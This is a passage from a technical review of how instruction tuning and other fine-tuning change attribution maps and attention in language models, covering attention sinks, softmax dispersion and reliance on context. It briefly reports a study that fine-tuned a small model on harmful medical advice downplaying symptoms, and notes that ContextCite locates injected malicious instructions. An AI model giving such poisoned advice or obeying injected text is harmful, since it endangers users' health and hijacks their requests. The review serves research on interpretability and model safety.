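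$$a_n = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} S_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} S_{n,m}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}} .$$

If a token has the same score for $k$ response tokens and zero for the rest, its density is $k^{3/4}$. That is 1 for a token that matters for one response token and 8 for a token that matters for sixteen. Since all surviving scores are 8, 9 or 10, density is close to a count of the response tokens that a prompt token strongly influences. (The paper states that, of two tokens with the same total, the one with the higher maximum gets the higher density. The printed formula does the reverse: scores of 9 and 9 give 1.68, while 10 and 8 give 1.65. With the threshold in place, the difference hardly matters.)

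The researchers also labelled each response as having followed the instruction or not. The label was generous: a response passed if it offered information relevant to the request, even if it was badly organised or factually wrong. The average densities on instruction words were:

| Test set | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
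| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

(A further normalisation across prompts means that these averages are no longer counts.)

Vicuna's density is 14 to 23 percent higher than LLaMA's, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.038 on MT-Bench and far lower on the other two test sets). But the standard deviations are around 0.5, so the two models' densities overlap a lot. On every test set, the gap within Vicuna between responses that followed the instruction and those that didn't is larger than the gap between the two models.

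The models are hard to compare because each model's map is computed for its own response. On Self-Instruct and LIMA, LLaMA's average is almost the same as Vicuna's for responses that did not follow the instruction, so LLaMA may score lower only because it follows instructions less often. Computing both models' maps for the same responses would test this.

Two of the paper's cases show that density is only a loose indicator of whether a model follows instructions. One prompt asks whether job creation or technological progress should have priority in an age of automation. Vicuna repeated the question's wording in a string of contradictory statements, and because the whole prompt was an instruction, it seemed to be using the instruction heavily. The other prompt asks for a wordy sentence to be rewritten more clearly. Vicuna did this reasonably well, but the map showed no steady influence from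 the word "Rewrite". The only instruction tokens with a steady influence were the first three, "The sentence you", along with the template labels "Input:" and "Output:". Wu and colleagues conclude that the model may only appear to follow instructions. The gradient may also have missed the influence of "Rewrite", and deleting that word and scoring the same response again would help show whether it did.

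### Is wider influence a form of spreading?

A map of a whole response is a grid, with a row for each prompt token and a column for each response token. Importance density measures how far influence extends along a row. Spread, measured by normalised entropy, reflects how many prompt tokens share the score, either in one column or after summing the columns. Density and spread can change in opposite directions.

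In a hypothetical example, a prompt contains the word "Translate" and five words to translate, and the response has five words. Before tuning, each response word gets 0.9 of its score from the word it translates and 0.1 from "Translate". After tuning, it gets 0.5 from each.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density of "Translate" | 0 | 3.3 |
| Normalised entropy for one response word | 0.18 | 0.39 |
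| Normalised entropy of the summed map | 0.99 | 0.84 |

After tuning, every response word depends on two prompt words instead of mostly one, so a user who clicks on a single response word would see a wider map (one column). The summed map for the whole response would look sharper, because "Translate" now holds half of the total and stands out from the five other words.

If anything, the higher density on instruction words suggests that Vicuna's summed maps are more concentrated on the instruction, rather than more spread over the prompt. It doesn't prove this, because the 70 percent threshold removes the faint scores that make a map look spread. If tuning had added a low background of attribution to every context word, it would not have shown up in the density. The rescaling also hides weak dependence on the prompt. If a response token's top score is positive, the prompt token with that score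 gets a full 10, even if the response token depended almost entirely on the earlier response.

Wu and colleagues also measured distribution over the prompt by dividing every sentence into four parts of equal length and calculating each part's share of the sentence's total density. In all the models, the first and last parts had larger shares than the middle, giving a U-shaped curve. The curve was flatter in the instruction-tuned models, Vicuna and Alpaca, than in LLaMA, so in this coarse sense instruction tuning made the maps more even. They connect the U shape with the finding that language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, but a quarter of a sentence is a much smaller unit, so the result is only weak evidence about whole documents.

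### Attention with and without an instruction

Attention weights in the same family of models also changed little overall. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna at the 7B and 13B sizes. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 instruction examples generated by GPT-3. The models read five English science articles one sentence at a time. Each article had about 30 sentences of about ten words each. The researchers averaged the attention weights over the heads.

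To compare two models, they measured the divergence between how each model's words divided their attention among earlier words. (They call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their formula averages the two Kullback–Leibler divergences directly, without the midpoint distribution $m$ of the usual definition.) Any two training runs differ a little, so they needed a reference value. They used the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B that had the same training data and differed only in separators and a detail of the loss. This reference controls only for small technical differences, not for fine-tuning itself.

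On plain sentences, model size affected attention more than instruction tuning did. Going from 7B to 13B changed attention by more than the reference in all three families, while instruction tuning did so in only one of the four pairs of base and tuned models, LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B.

Gao and colleagues got a different result when they put an instruction before each sentence, either "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:". Attention within the sentence changed in all the models, including LLaMA, especially in the early layers. The effect faded towards the later layers in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of five random words did not produce this pattern. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the base model's existing sensitivity to instructions in the layers closest to the output.

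Wu and colleagues found a related change in the parameters of the attention heads, without running the models on any text. They listed the word pairs that each head favours, then looked at the heads that had gained or lost pairs for a given verb. In the first eight layers, 66 percent of these heads had gained pairs for instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify", compared with 50 percent for ordinary verbs. For Mistral and its instruction-tuned version, the figures were 69 and 53 percent. The two studies locate the change in different layers, but they don't contradict each other, because Wu and colleagues looked at which words the heads can connect, while the other study looked at where attention goes in real sentences.

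Gao and colleagues also tested how well three fixed patterns, none of which depends on word meaning, predict the attention weights: attention to the first word, to the previous word, and to the word itself. The fit improved after instruction tuning, mainly in the later layers, although by less than it worsened with a larger model. This would fit better with attention dilution, in which relevant content gets too small a share of attention, but the study did not mark any words as relevant and so did not test that. It is not spreading, since a head that attends only to the first word is as concentrated as a head can be.

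*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* gives a reason for caution about inferring attribution from attention. Across all the models and tasks studied, fine-tuning changed attention fairly evenly over the layers, but the components that causally affected the output were concentrated in a few layers. A layer's attention can therefore change a lot even if the output depends little on that layer. The result concerns layers rather than input words, but it means that the size of the overall change in attention does not directly indicate how much the attribution map has changed.

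### Harmful medical advice and the word "mild"

Specialising a model can shift attribution onto particular words. Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5 0.5B on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from getting help. Before this training, the model recommended urgent care for 29 percent of 93 prompts describing urgent situations. The training lowered that rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). A placebo model trained on correct advice showed no significant change.

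The researchers then computed integrated gradients for a prompt about a headache, using all-zero embeddings as the baseline, and summed the scores over the response tokens. "Headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model's map. The delta-attribution showed that "headache" had gained weight but "mild" had gained the most. "Mild" also came first in all three repetitions of the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

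The training data may explain this. Ciaperoni and colleagues took a similar target response and searched for the fine-tuning examples whose gradients aligned most closely with its gradient. The top example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, which can be signs of a heart attack, but the response attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain and recommended relaxing. Training on such answers would plausibly make a model more sensitive to any word in the prompt that makes a symptom sound harmless.

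This is the most direct before-and-after comparison of attribution scores among these studies, but it doesn't show either a general spread or a concentration, because the researchers did not report the entropy of either map. A gain for one word can raise or lower entropy. If "mild" already had one of the highest scores, a further gain would concentrate the map, but if it had a low score next to a dominant "headache", a gain could make the shares more equal.

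The evidence is also limited because the token scores come from one example prompt and the smallest of the four models. The three seeds show that the result doesn't depend on the randomness of training, but it may not hold for other prompts. The placebo model was a control for the behaviour but not for the map, so training on good medical advice might also have made "mild" more important. That would be reasonable, since a doctor also needs to know whether a symptom is mild.

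When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's vectors in the third-to-last layer with those of the original model, the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 percentage points. The same replacement in an early layer had no significant effect. These results connect the behaviour to a late layer but don't test the role of the word "mild". Testing that would require replacing the word in many prompts and comparing the effect on the original, harmful and placebo models.

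### More diffuse reasoning in a distilled model

Only one of the studies reports normalised entropy for attribution scores, and it compares finished models. Wei and colleagues applied their ablation method, AttriCoT, to the step-by-step reasoning of four models on five sets of mathematics, science and logic problems. Each step's map covers the sentences or lines of the prompt and all the earlier reasoning steps. The scores were generally most spread out in DS-Qwen3-8B, followed by Qwen3-8B, and more concentrated in DS-Llama-8B and DS-Qwen-14B.

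"DS" stands for distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Comparing the first two models doesn't show that distillation caused the spread, because the two were trained differently and may not share a starting point. Wei and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B as the counterpart without DeepSeek's distillation, but it is itself a finished reasoning model, and having the same architecture doesn't make it the checkpoint from which the distillation started. Distillation also doesn't predict the order of the four models, since the two with the most concentrated scores are distilled as well.

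Another problem is that the maps were made from each model's own reasoning chains, which varied in length. DS-Qwen3-8B wrote the longest chains and DS-Qwen-14B the shortest. Wei and colleagues say that normalising the entropy only partly corrects for this, and the remaining effect can be large. Suppose a step really depends on one earlier step, with a score of 1, and every other earlier step has a noise score of 0.02. With 20 earlier steps, the normalised entropy is 0.47. With 100 it is 0.80, although the step still depends on only one other.

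This is a realistic worry because a given amount of noise accounts for more of the total when the raw scores are small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average absolute score was 0.047 for DS-Qwen3-8B, 0.074 for Qwen3-8B and 0.226 for DS-Qwen-14B. The average generally falls as the output gets longer.

The deletion tests suggest that noise may not be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues removed up to a fifth of the earlier steps, highest-scoring first, and measured how much less probable each later step became. On all five datasets, the effect was smaller for DS-Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-8B. The area under the curve was 98 against 148 on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and 174 against 292 on logic puzzles. This would be expected if DS-Qwen3-8B really relied on more steps, but also if its long chains state the same intermediate result several times, because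 removing one mention leaves the others.

Within a response, the entropy tended to rise slowly or stay level during the reasoning and then drop sharply at the end. The final parts of a response therefore seem to depend on relatively few earlier steps, even in models whose reasoning is diffuse. Averaging the entropy over the whole response would hide this drop.

### Tuned models often rely on a few sentences

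Instruction tuning certainly doesn't prevent concentrated maps. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, traced statements by the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini back to sentences in the context. Their method, ContextCite, fits a linear model to the statement's probability $f$ under random ablations:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i .$$

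Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the context and 0 if it is removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left side is the logit of the probability, which, unlike the probability, can take any value. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets weak weights to exactly zero.

In one example, the model used a 98-sentence article to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The method needed only 32 ablations to find this.

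LASSO produces sparse maps by design, so a sparse map isn't evidence that the model relies on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this separately by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two. For Llama 3 8B, the count was often small, even in long contexts, both when the model summarised news articles and when it answered questions. LASSO also predicted the effects of new ablations better than ordinary regression did with few ablations to learn from, which is typical when only a few of the true effects are large.

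Like other one-at-a-time ablations, this count can miss a fact that the context states twice. The threshold also ignores weak influences, which can add up. Twenty sentences that each change the probability by a factor of 1.1 would together change it by a factor of about 6.7 if their effects multiply, but none of them would count.

Another experiment suggests that the rest of the context does have some effect. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring sentences and had Llama 3 8B answer again, its answers improved on two question-answering datasets. So text that seemed unimportant for a given statement must have influenced some of the answers, probably as a distractor. An attribution map of a fixed response can easily miss this, because it measures what contributed to the answer the model gave, not how close the model came to giving another one.

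A concentrated map is not always a good sign, because the model may be relying on text it should ignore. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, and when such an attack succeeded, the map correctly gave the injected text the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

The same study gives another reason not to substitute attention for attribution. Average attention identified the influential sentences almost as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. If its accuracy differs that much between two instruction-tuned models, it could also differ between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

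### Direction, size and gaps

| Study | Base model and its fine-tuned version compared? | Evidence | Spread over the input measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Gradient scores | Only by quarter of a sentence |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Attention weights | No |
| Ciaperoni and colleagues | Yes, starting from an instruction-tuned model | Integrated gradients | No |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Ablation | Yes, including earlier reasoning |
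| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | No | Ablation | As a count of relevant sentences |

None of these studies both compares a model before and after fine-tuning and properly measures spread, so they don't show that fine-tuning generally spreads attribution maps. The evidence fits better with attribution shifting towards particular words depending on the training data, such as instruction words after instruction tuning and "mild" after training on advice that plays down symptoms.

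Instruction tuning seems to change the maps only modestly. Importance density rose by 14 to 23 percent, though part of that rise may come from differences in the responses. On plain sentences, most attention changes were no larger than those between two releases of the same model. There is no comparable figure for specialised models. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* compares maps from several kinds of fine-tuning on 79 building-rule samples, but it uses cosine similarity, which measures how well two maps agree, not how spread out either one is.

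The largest gap in the evidence is for long contexts. The attention comparison used sentences of about ten words, and the medical result concerns a short question. ContextCite used whole Wikipedia articles, but only with models that were already instruction-tuned. These results can't rule out that fine-tuning spreads the map of a 5,000-word document while barely changing the map of a short prompt.

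## Why attention thins out over a long context

Part of the difficulty with long documents exists before fine-tuning. A standard transformer divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens it can attend to, so every added token competes with the relevant ones. Most of the evidence below is about attention weights, which are not attribution scores.

### The softmax arithmetic

An attention head first gives every visible position a score $z_j$, which measures how well a "key" vector from that position matches a "query" vector from the current one. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

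$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{z_k}} .$$

Suppose that one relevant token leads the $T-1$ others by $d$, and that the others all have the same score. The relevant token's weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^d}{e^d + T - 1} .$$

| Context length $T$ | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

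The relevant token has the same score in the last row as in the first, but attention is split among far more tokens. To keep the same weight, its score lead over the other tokens has to grow by ln 10, about 2.3, every time the context gets ten times longer.

Real scores are less uniform than this. If a relevant sentence has 20 tokens that each score 5 above the rest, together they get 0.23 of the attention in a 10,000-token context. But a single distractor that scores as high as the relevant token gets as much attention as 148 ordinary tokens, since $e^5$ is about 148.

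Tokens in the response also compete for attention. *LaPA²* (2025) tracked the share of attention that a fixed-length prefix received as a model generated text. That share fell roughly in inverse proportion to the total length, as it would if all tokens had similar attention scores.

### Does attention have to disperse?

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this result. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds $\delta$, then every weight over $n$ tokens satisfies

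$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\, e^{\delta/\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. With $\delta$ and $\theta$ fixed, every weight goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The gap between attention scores is bounded under the paper's assumptions, which are a finite vocabulary and continuous layers made only of feedforward networks and softmax attention over the whole context. Such layers produce vectors within a bounded region, however long the input, so the scores are bounded too.

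The theorem guarantees dispersion eventually, but the length at which it starts to matter depends on the gap $\delta$. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B. By the formula, a head with that gap can't give any token more than about 0.07 of its attention at that length. For the head with the largest gap, 14.8, the formula sets no limit until the context reaches about 2.6 million tokens, so some heads can stay sharp over any ordinary document.

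Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent on sets of 16, 70.1 percent on sets of 512, and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384.

Several methods try to keep attention sharp over longer contexts. One, from Veličković and colleagues, lowers the temperature when a head's entropy is high. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on 512 items only from 70.1 to 72.5 percent. It worked better with fine-tuning. On nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks, a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned with the adaptive temperature beat one fine-tuned without it. Veličković and colleagues still call the method ad hoc, and the theorem still applies to it.

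Another remedy, Scalable-Softmax, multiplies the scores by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the context length and $s$ is a tuned constant. With natural logarithms, a lead of $d$ then gives a weight of

$$\frac{N^{sd}}{N^{sd} + N - 1},$$

which no longer shrinks towards zero if $sd$ is at least 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which blames softmax dispersion for retrieval failures at the scale of a million tokens, starts training with $s = 0.43$. At that value, a lead of about 2.3 is enough at any length.

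Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested a milder form of length scaling on a small model (345 million parameters) that they had trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens. The mean entropy of its attention rose from 4.44 at that length to 7.07 at 64K, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 85 tokens and then almost 1,200. They then multiplied the query vectors by a factor that grows slowly with position and reaches only 1.2 at 64K, which halved the rise in entropy. The model's accuracy at finding one planted fact in a 64K context rose from 1 to 100 percent, and from 0 to 83 percent when the text contained several similar facts. Since the model's weights had not changed, diluted attention must have caused much of the failure. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments, accuracy rose from 0 to only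 21 percent.

Sparse attention gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that if only $k$ tokens can have nonzero weight, the entropy can't exceed $\log k$, however long the context is. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) makes the same argument for α-entmax, a relative of softmax that can produce exact zeros. However, the mechanism still has to select the right tokens.

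### Why the first token attracts attention

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, instead of focusing on the relevant words or spreading it evenly over the others. This token, called an attention sink, is often a marker that only signals the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average, as do 78 percent in the 405B model.

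One cause is softmax, whose weights have to add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when the text contains nothing that it responds to. The other cause is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that this token also never takes in information from any other token, which makes it a stable place for surplus attention.

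The surplus attention on the first token does little. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B, the key of the first token has nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which gives it high scores. But its value vector, the content that a head passes on, is much shorter than average, so a head that attends mostly to the first token is effectively switched off. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker.

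*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one kind of task, in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model put weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, it would have to shrink their vectors to almost nothing, and then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. The weight must go to the first token instead. For models with several layers, the proof only guarantees a sink in at least one layer and position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, can solve the same task without a sink. Gu and colleagues likewise found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used unnormalised sigmoid attention.

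Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also limit how much information blends between tokens. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more if the start marker had been removed. Small models they trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts had more. These explanations are compatible, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several more.

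When Barbero and colleagues left out the start marker for a model that had always seen it in training, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. An attribution map computed without the marker may therefore describe a badly disturbed model.

It's less clear whether sinks hurt the use of long documents. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that can scale a head's output down to nearly zero, which makes the sink unnecessary. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. At 32K tokens, a length the models had trained on, the gated model scored barely higher than the ungated one on a long-context benchmark (79.8 against 79.5). After both models were extended to 128K without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 against 31.7. The gate changes more than the sink, so removing the sink may not account for all of that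 difference.

### Concentrated on the wrong token

A sink can take attention away from relevant content (attention dilution) while keeping entropy low. With the softmax formula, three heads reading 1,000 tokens might look like this:

| Head | Weight on the relevant token | Weight on the first token | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focused: the relevant token leads by 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.0004 | 0.50 |
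| Scattered: the relevant token leads by 5 | 0.13 | 0.0009 | 0.93 |
| Sink: the relevant token leads by 5, the first token by 8 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

The sink head has the lowest entropy but also puts the least attention on the relevant token. Someone who checked for dilution using entropy alone would find it in the scattered head and miss it in the sink head.

*FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method against dilution, reports something similar in a real model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in the standard way on multi-turn conversations and measured where the response tokens attended in a 4,096-token sample. Five tokens at the sink received 30.1 percent of the attention, while the prompts and tool outputs combined, which made up the content of the context, received only 13.5 percent.

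However, the sink head in the table is not necessarily the worst at using the relevant token. A sink reduces all the other weights by the same factor, so the relevant token still gets 148 times as much attention as any ordinary one. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs roughly the same mixture as the scattered head, but at a smaller scale.

Attention can also focus on the wrong content. Hu and colleagues compared two sparse architectures, NSA and HiLS, that select a fixed number of text blocks. Between 8K and 64K, the entropy of both changed little (by 0.31 and 0.20 on average). But NSA's accuracy at finding one planted fact fell from 89 percent at 8K to 25 percent at 32K, while HiLS still scored 99 percent at 512K. The difference seems to come from how they select blocks. At 64K, HiLS ranked a block with the evidence first in at least one layer in 98 percent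 of cases, compared with 10 percent for NSA.

### Tokens mix across layers

So far, we have treated the attention weight on a position as the weight on the word at that position. This is only correct in the first layer, because the vectors in later layers already contain information from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2019) raised this problem.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, is meant to trace the mixture back to the input. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix, rescales the rows, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which a position keeps its own earlier vector.

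For example, suppose that in the last layer of a model with a 1,000-token input, a head puts 0.95 of its attention on position 601 and spreads the rest evenly. The normalised entropy of its attention is 0.08. Suppose also that 0.60 of the vector at position 601 comes evenly from the 600 tokens before it, and that the vector at every other position comes only from its own token. Token 601 then accounts for only 0.38 of the head's input (0.95 × 0.40), and the 600 earlier tokens account for about 0.60. The normalised entropy over the input tokens is 0.68.

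Mixing also favours early tokens, because they have more paths to the last position. With three tokens, no residual connection and even attention to all the positions the causal mask allows, each token makes up a third of the last position's vector after one layer. After two layers, the first token's share is 0.61, the second's is 0.28 and the third's is 0.11. This bias comes from the causal mask alone. In practice, models often attend more to the beginning and end of a long context than to the middle. Pei and colleagues attribute this U shape partly to position encodings that weaken attention over distance, and partly to the training data.

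Attention sinks and positional bias may have to be treated separately. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) found in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the two changed independently, but only in models of about a million parameters, which are too small to settle the question for models used in practice.

Mixing varies in strength with depth. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three phases in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention is broad and the tokens mix. Sinks then largely stop the mixing until about 85 percent of the way through. In the last layers, many heads attend sharply to a few positions, such as the previous token. It's therefore plausible that a final layer with sharp attention often reads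 vectors that already mixed in the early layers, but the study did not trace individual answers back to input words.

### From attention to attribution

None of these experiments produced an attribution map, so any conclusion about maps is an inference. Rollout isn't enough to support that inference. As Walker and Ewetz mention, rollout assumes that information is conserved from layer to layer. It also leaves out the feedforward networks and the length of the value vectors, and it counts everything a vector contains, whether or not a later layer uses it.

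Barbero and colleagues come closer with a bound on how sensitive the final vector at position $j$ is to the input token at position $i$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar a^{(\ell)} .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ is a constant, and $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention along one step of the path, summed over heads, with a term for the residual connection. The left side is closely related to a gradient attribution score. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and it leaves out how changing a token affects the attention weights.

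Even within a single head, the relevant token can keep its influence when attention thins out. At 10,000 tokens with a lead of 5, the relevant token has a weight of 0.015 and the others together have 0.985. But the head adds up vectors, and vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. If the value vectors all had length 1 and independent random directions, the weighted sum of the 9,999 irrelevant ones would have a length of about 0.010, compared with 0.015 for the relevant token's part.

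Real value vectors aren't independent, so the cancellation is probably weaker than in the example, but the example does show how measures can disagree. A map that adds up absolute scores might put nearly all the attribution on the background, while ablation might show that the relevant token matters more than any other. One could test how length affects maps by putting the same evidence into contexts of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and comparing ablation scores for the same answer.

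### What fine-tuning inherits and what it could add

Dispersion comes with softmax, so the base model has it already. Sinks also appear early. In a model with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw them emerge between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into pretraining. They also measured the percentage of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, in base models and their chat versions:

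| Model | Base | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 88.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 98.9 |

Instruction tuning hardly changed the sinks in three of the four models and reduced them somewhat in Mistral. Pei and colleagues measured attention after standard fine-tuning and after their own method, but not in the base model, so the 30.1 percent doesn't show that fine-tuning created or strengthened the sink.

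Fine-tuning could still change how far the relevant tokens' scores lead the others, but short examples might not prepare a model for long documents. Suppose fine-tuning on 100-token prompts raises the relevant token's weight to 0.95. Under the softmax formula, that takes a lead of 7.5. At 10,000 tokens, the same lead gives a weight of only 0.16, and a weight of 0.95 would need a lead of 12.2. Training on the short examples would do little to widen the lead that far, because the weight is already close to 1.

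Training on long examples does reward a larger lead, but the signal may be weak. A small increase in the lead changes the attention weight $a$ in proportion to $a(1-a)$. With a lead of 5, this factor is 0.24 at 100 tokens and 0.014 at 10,000, so the same increase has about 17 times less effect in the long context. Pei and colleagues make a related argument that diluted attention during fine-tuning weakens the signal from the relevant content.

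Training at one length can also damage performance at another. Hu and colleagues followed a HiLS model without explicit position encoding between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of pretraining on 8K contexts. Its average retrieval accuracy rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent at 8K but fell from 42.0 to 1.0 percent at 128K. Over the same period, it became easier to read a token's absolute position from the model's internal vectors, which suggests the model had adapted too closely to positions within the training length. Although this was pretraining with an unusual architecture, it's a good reason to test a fine-tuned model at the lengths people will use, since a test at the training length would have shown only the improvement.

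## How the fine-tuning loss can move reliance off the relevant words

A long context can weaken the signal from the relevant words, but the SFT loss could move a model's reliance elsewhere even in a short prompt. The loss depends on the prompt only through the probability of the example response, so it rewards the right tokens however the model arrives at them. (Putting loss on the prompt tokens as well would add targets but wouldn't change this.)

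Suppose five words always appear together in prompts whose answer is A, and never in prompts whose answer is B. A linear model sums one weight per word to get A's logit lead over B. The weights (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) both give a lead of 5, a probability of 0.993 for A and the same loss. But the normalised entropy of the attribution map is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Removing the first word lowers the probability of A to 0.5 in the first model, but only to 0.982 in the second.

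These two models have the same loss, but training may still favour one of them. All five weights receive the same gradient, so gradient descent from zero makes them equal. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, also favours the even solution, where that sum is 5 rather than 25. But fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, not from zero. If the base model already gives the right answer a high probability because of one relevant word, the gradients are small and may change those weights little.

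After fine-tuning, the model could rely more on knowledge stored in its weights or on cues scattered over the prompt. Training also makes the model more confident, which can distort a gradient-based map even if the model still relies on the same words.

### Answering from parametric knowledge

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked how far models followed the context during instruction tuning. They trained Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes over the data. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on prompts that contradict what the models learned in pretraining:

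- biographies of 500 real people with names, achievements and other details swapped
- 400 questions about invented world events, such as an earthquake that makes Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat
- famous quotations that the model must end differently, for example with "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow"

Counterfactual accuracy is the share of outputs that contain the answer given in the prompt, and parametric accuracy is the share that contain the answer the model learned in pretraining.

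When Llama2-7B trained on TULU, its counterfactual accuracy on world events rose from 40 to almost 90 percent and then gradually declined. On quotations, it rose from 40 to 70 percent before falling. The same rise and fall appeared across the model families and datasets, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The average score on four standard benchmarks, including the reading comprehension test SQuAD, kept improving, so a developer who watched only those benchmarks would have missed the decline. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the decline either.

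Goyal and colleagues then looked for the training examples responsible, using Llama2-7B and mostly Alpaca. Removing the 5 percent of examples that mentioned countries or their capitals did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so the model had not simply memorised conflicting facts. Keeping only the examples with an input context, about 30 percent of the data, did not stop it either. Removing the quarter of examples whose responses the model found easiest to predict without the context nearly stopped it. The same filter worked on SQuAD.

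The remaining examples are "context-critical", which means the model cannot produce the response without the context. In the other examples, the context repeats something the model has already learned, or the response reveals the context. For instance, if the task is to list a given country's top goalscorers, the first name in the example response reveals the country, and the model can predict the other names from memory.

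To explain the rise and fall, the researchers analysed a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Attention determines how much the first token (the context) and the second (the subject) each contribute to the answer. In a simplified version with invented numbers, let $a$ be the share of attention on the context, with the rest on the subject. The right answer's logit lead is $6a$ in a context-critical example and $3a + 6(1-a)$ in an example whose fact the model already knows. Each example pushes $a$ in proportion to $(1-p)$ times the effect of $a$ on the lead, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer.

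| Attention on the context | Push towards the context | Push towards the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.107 |

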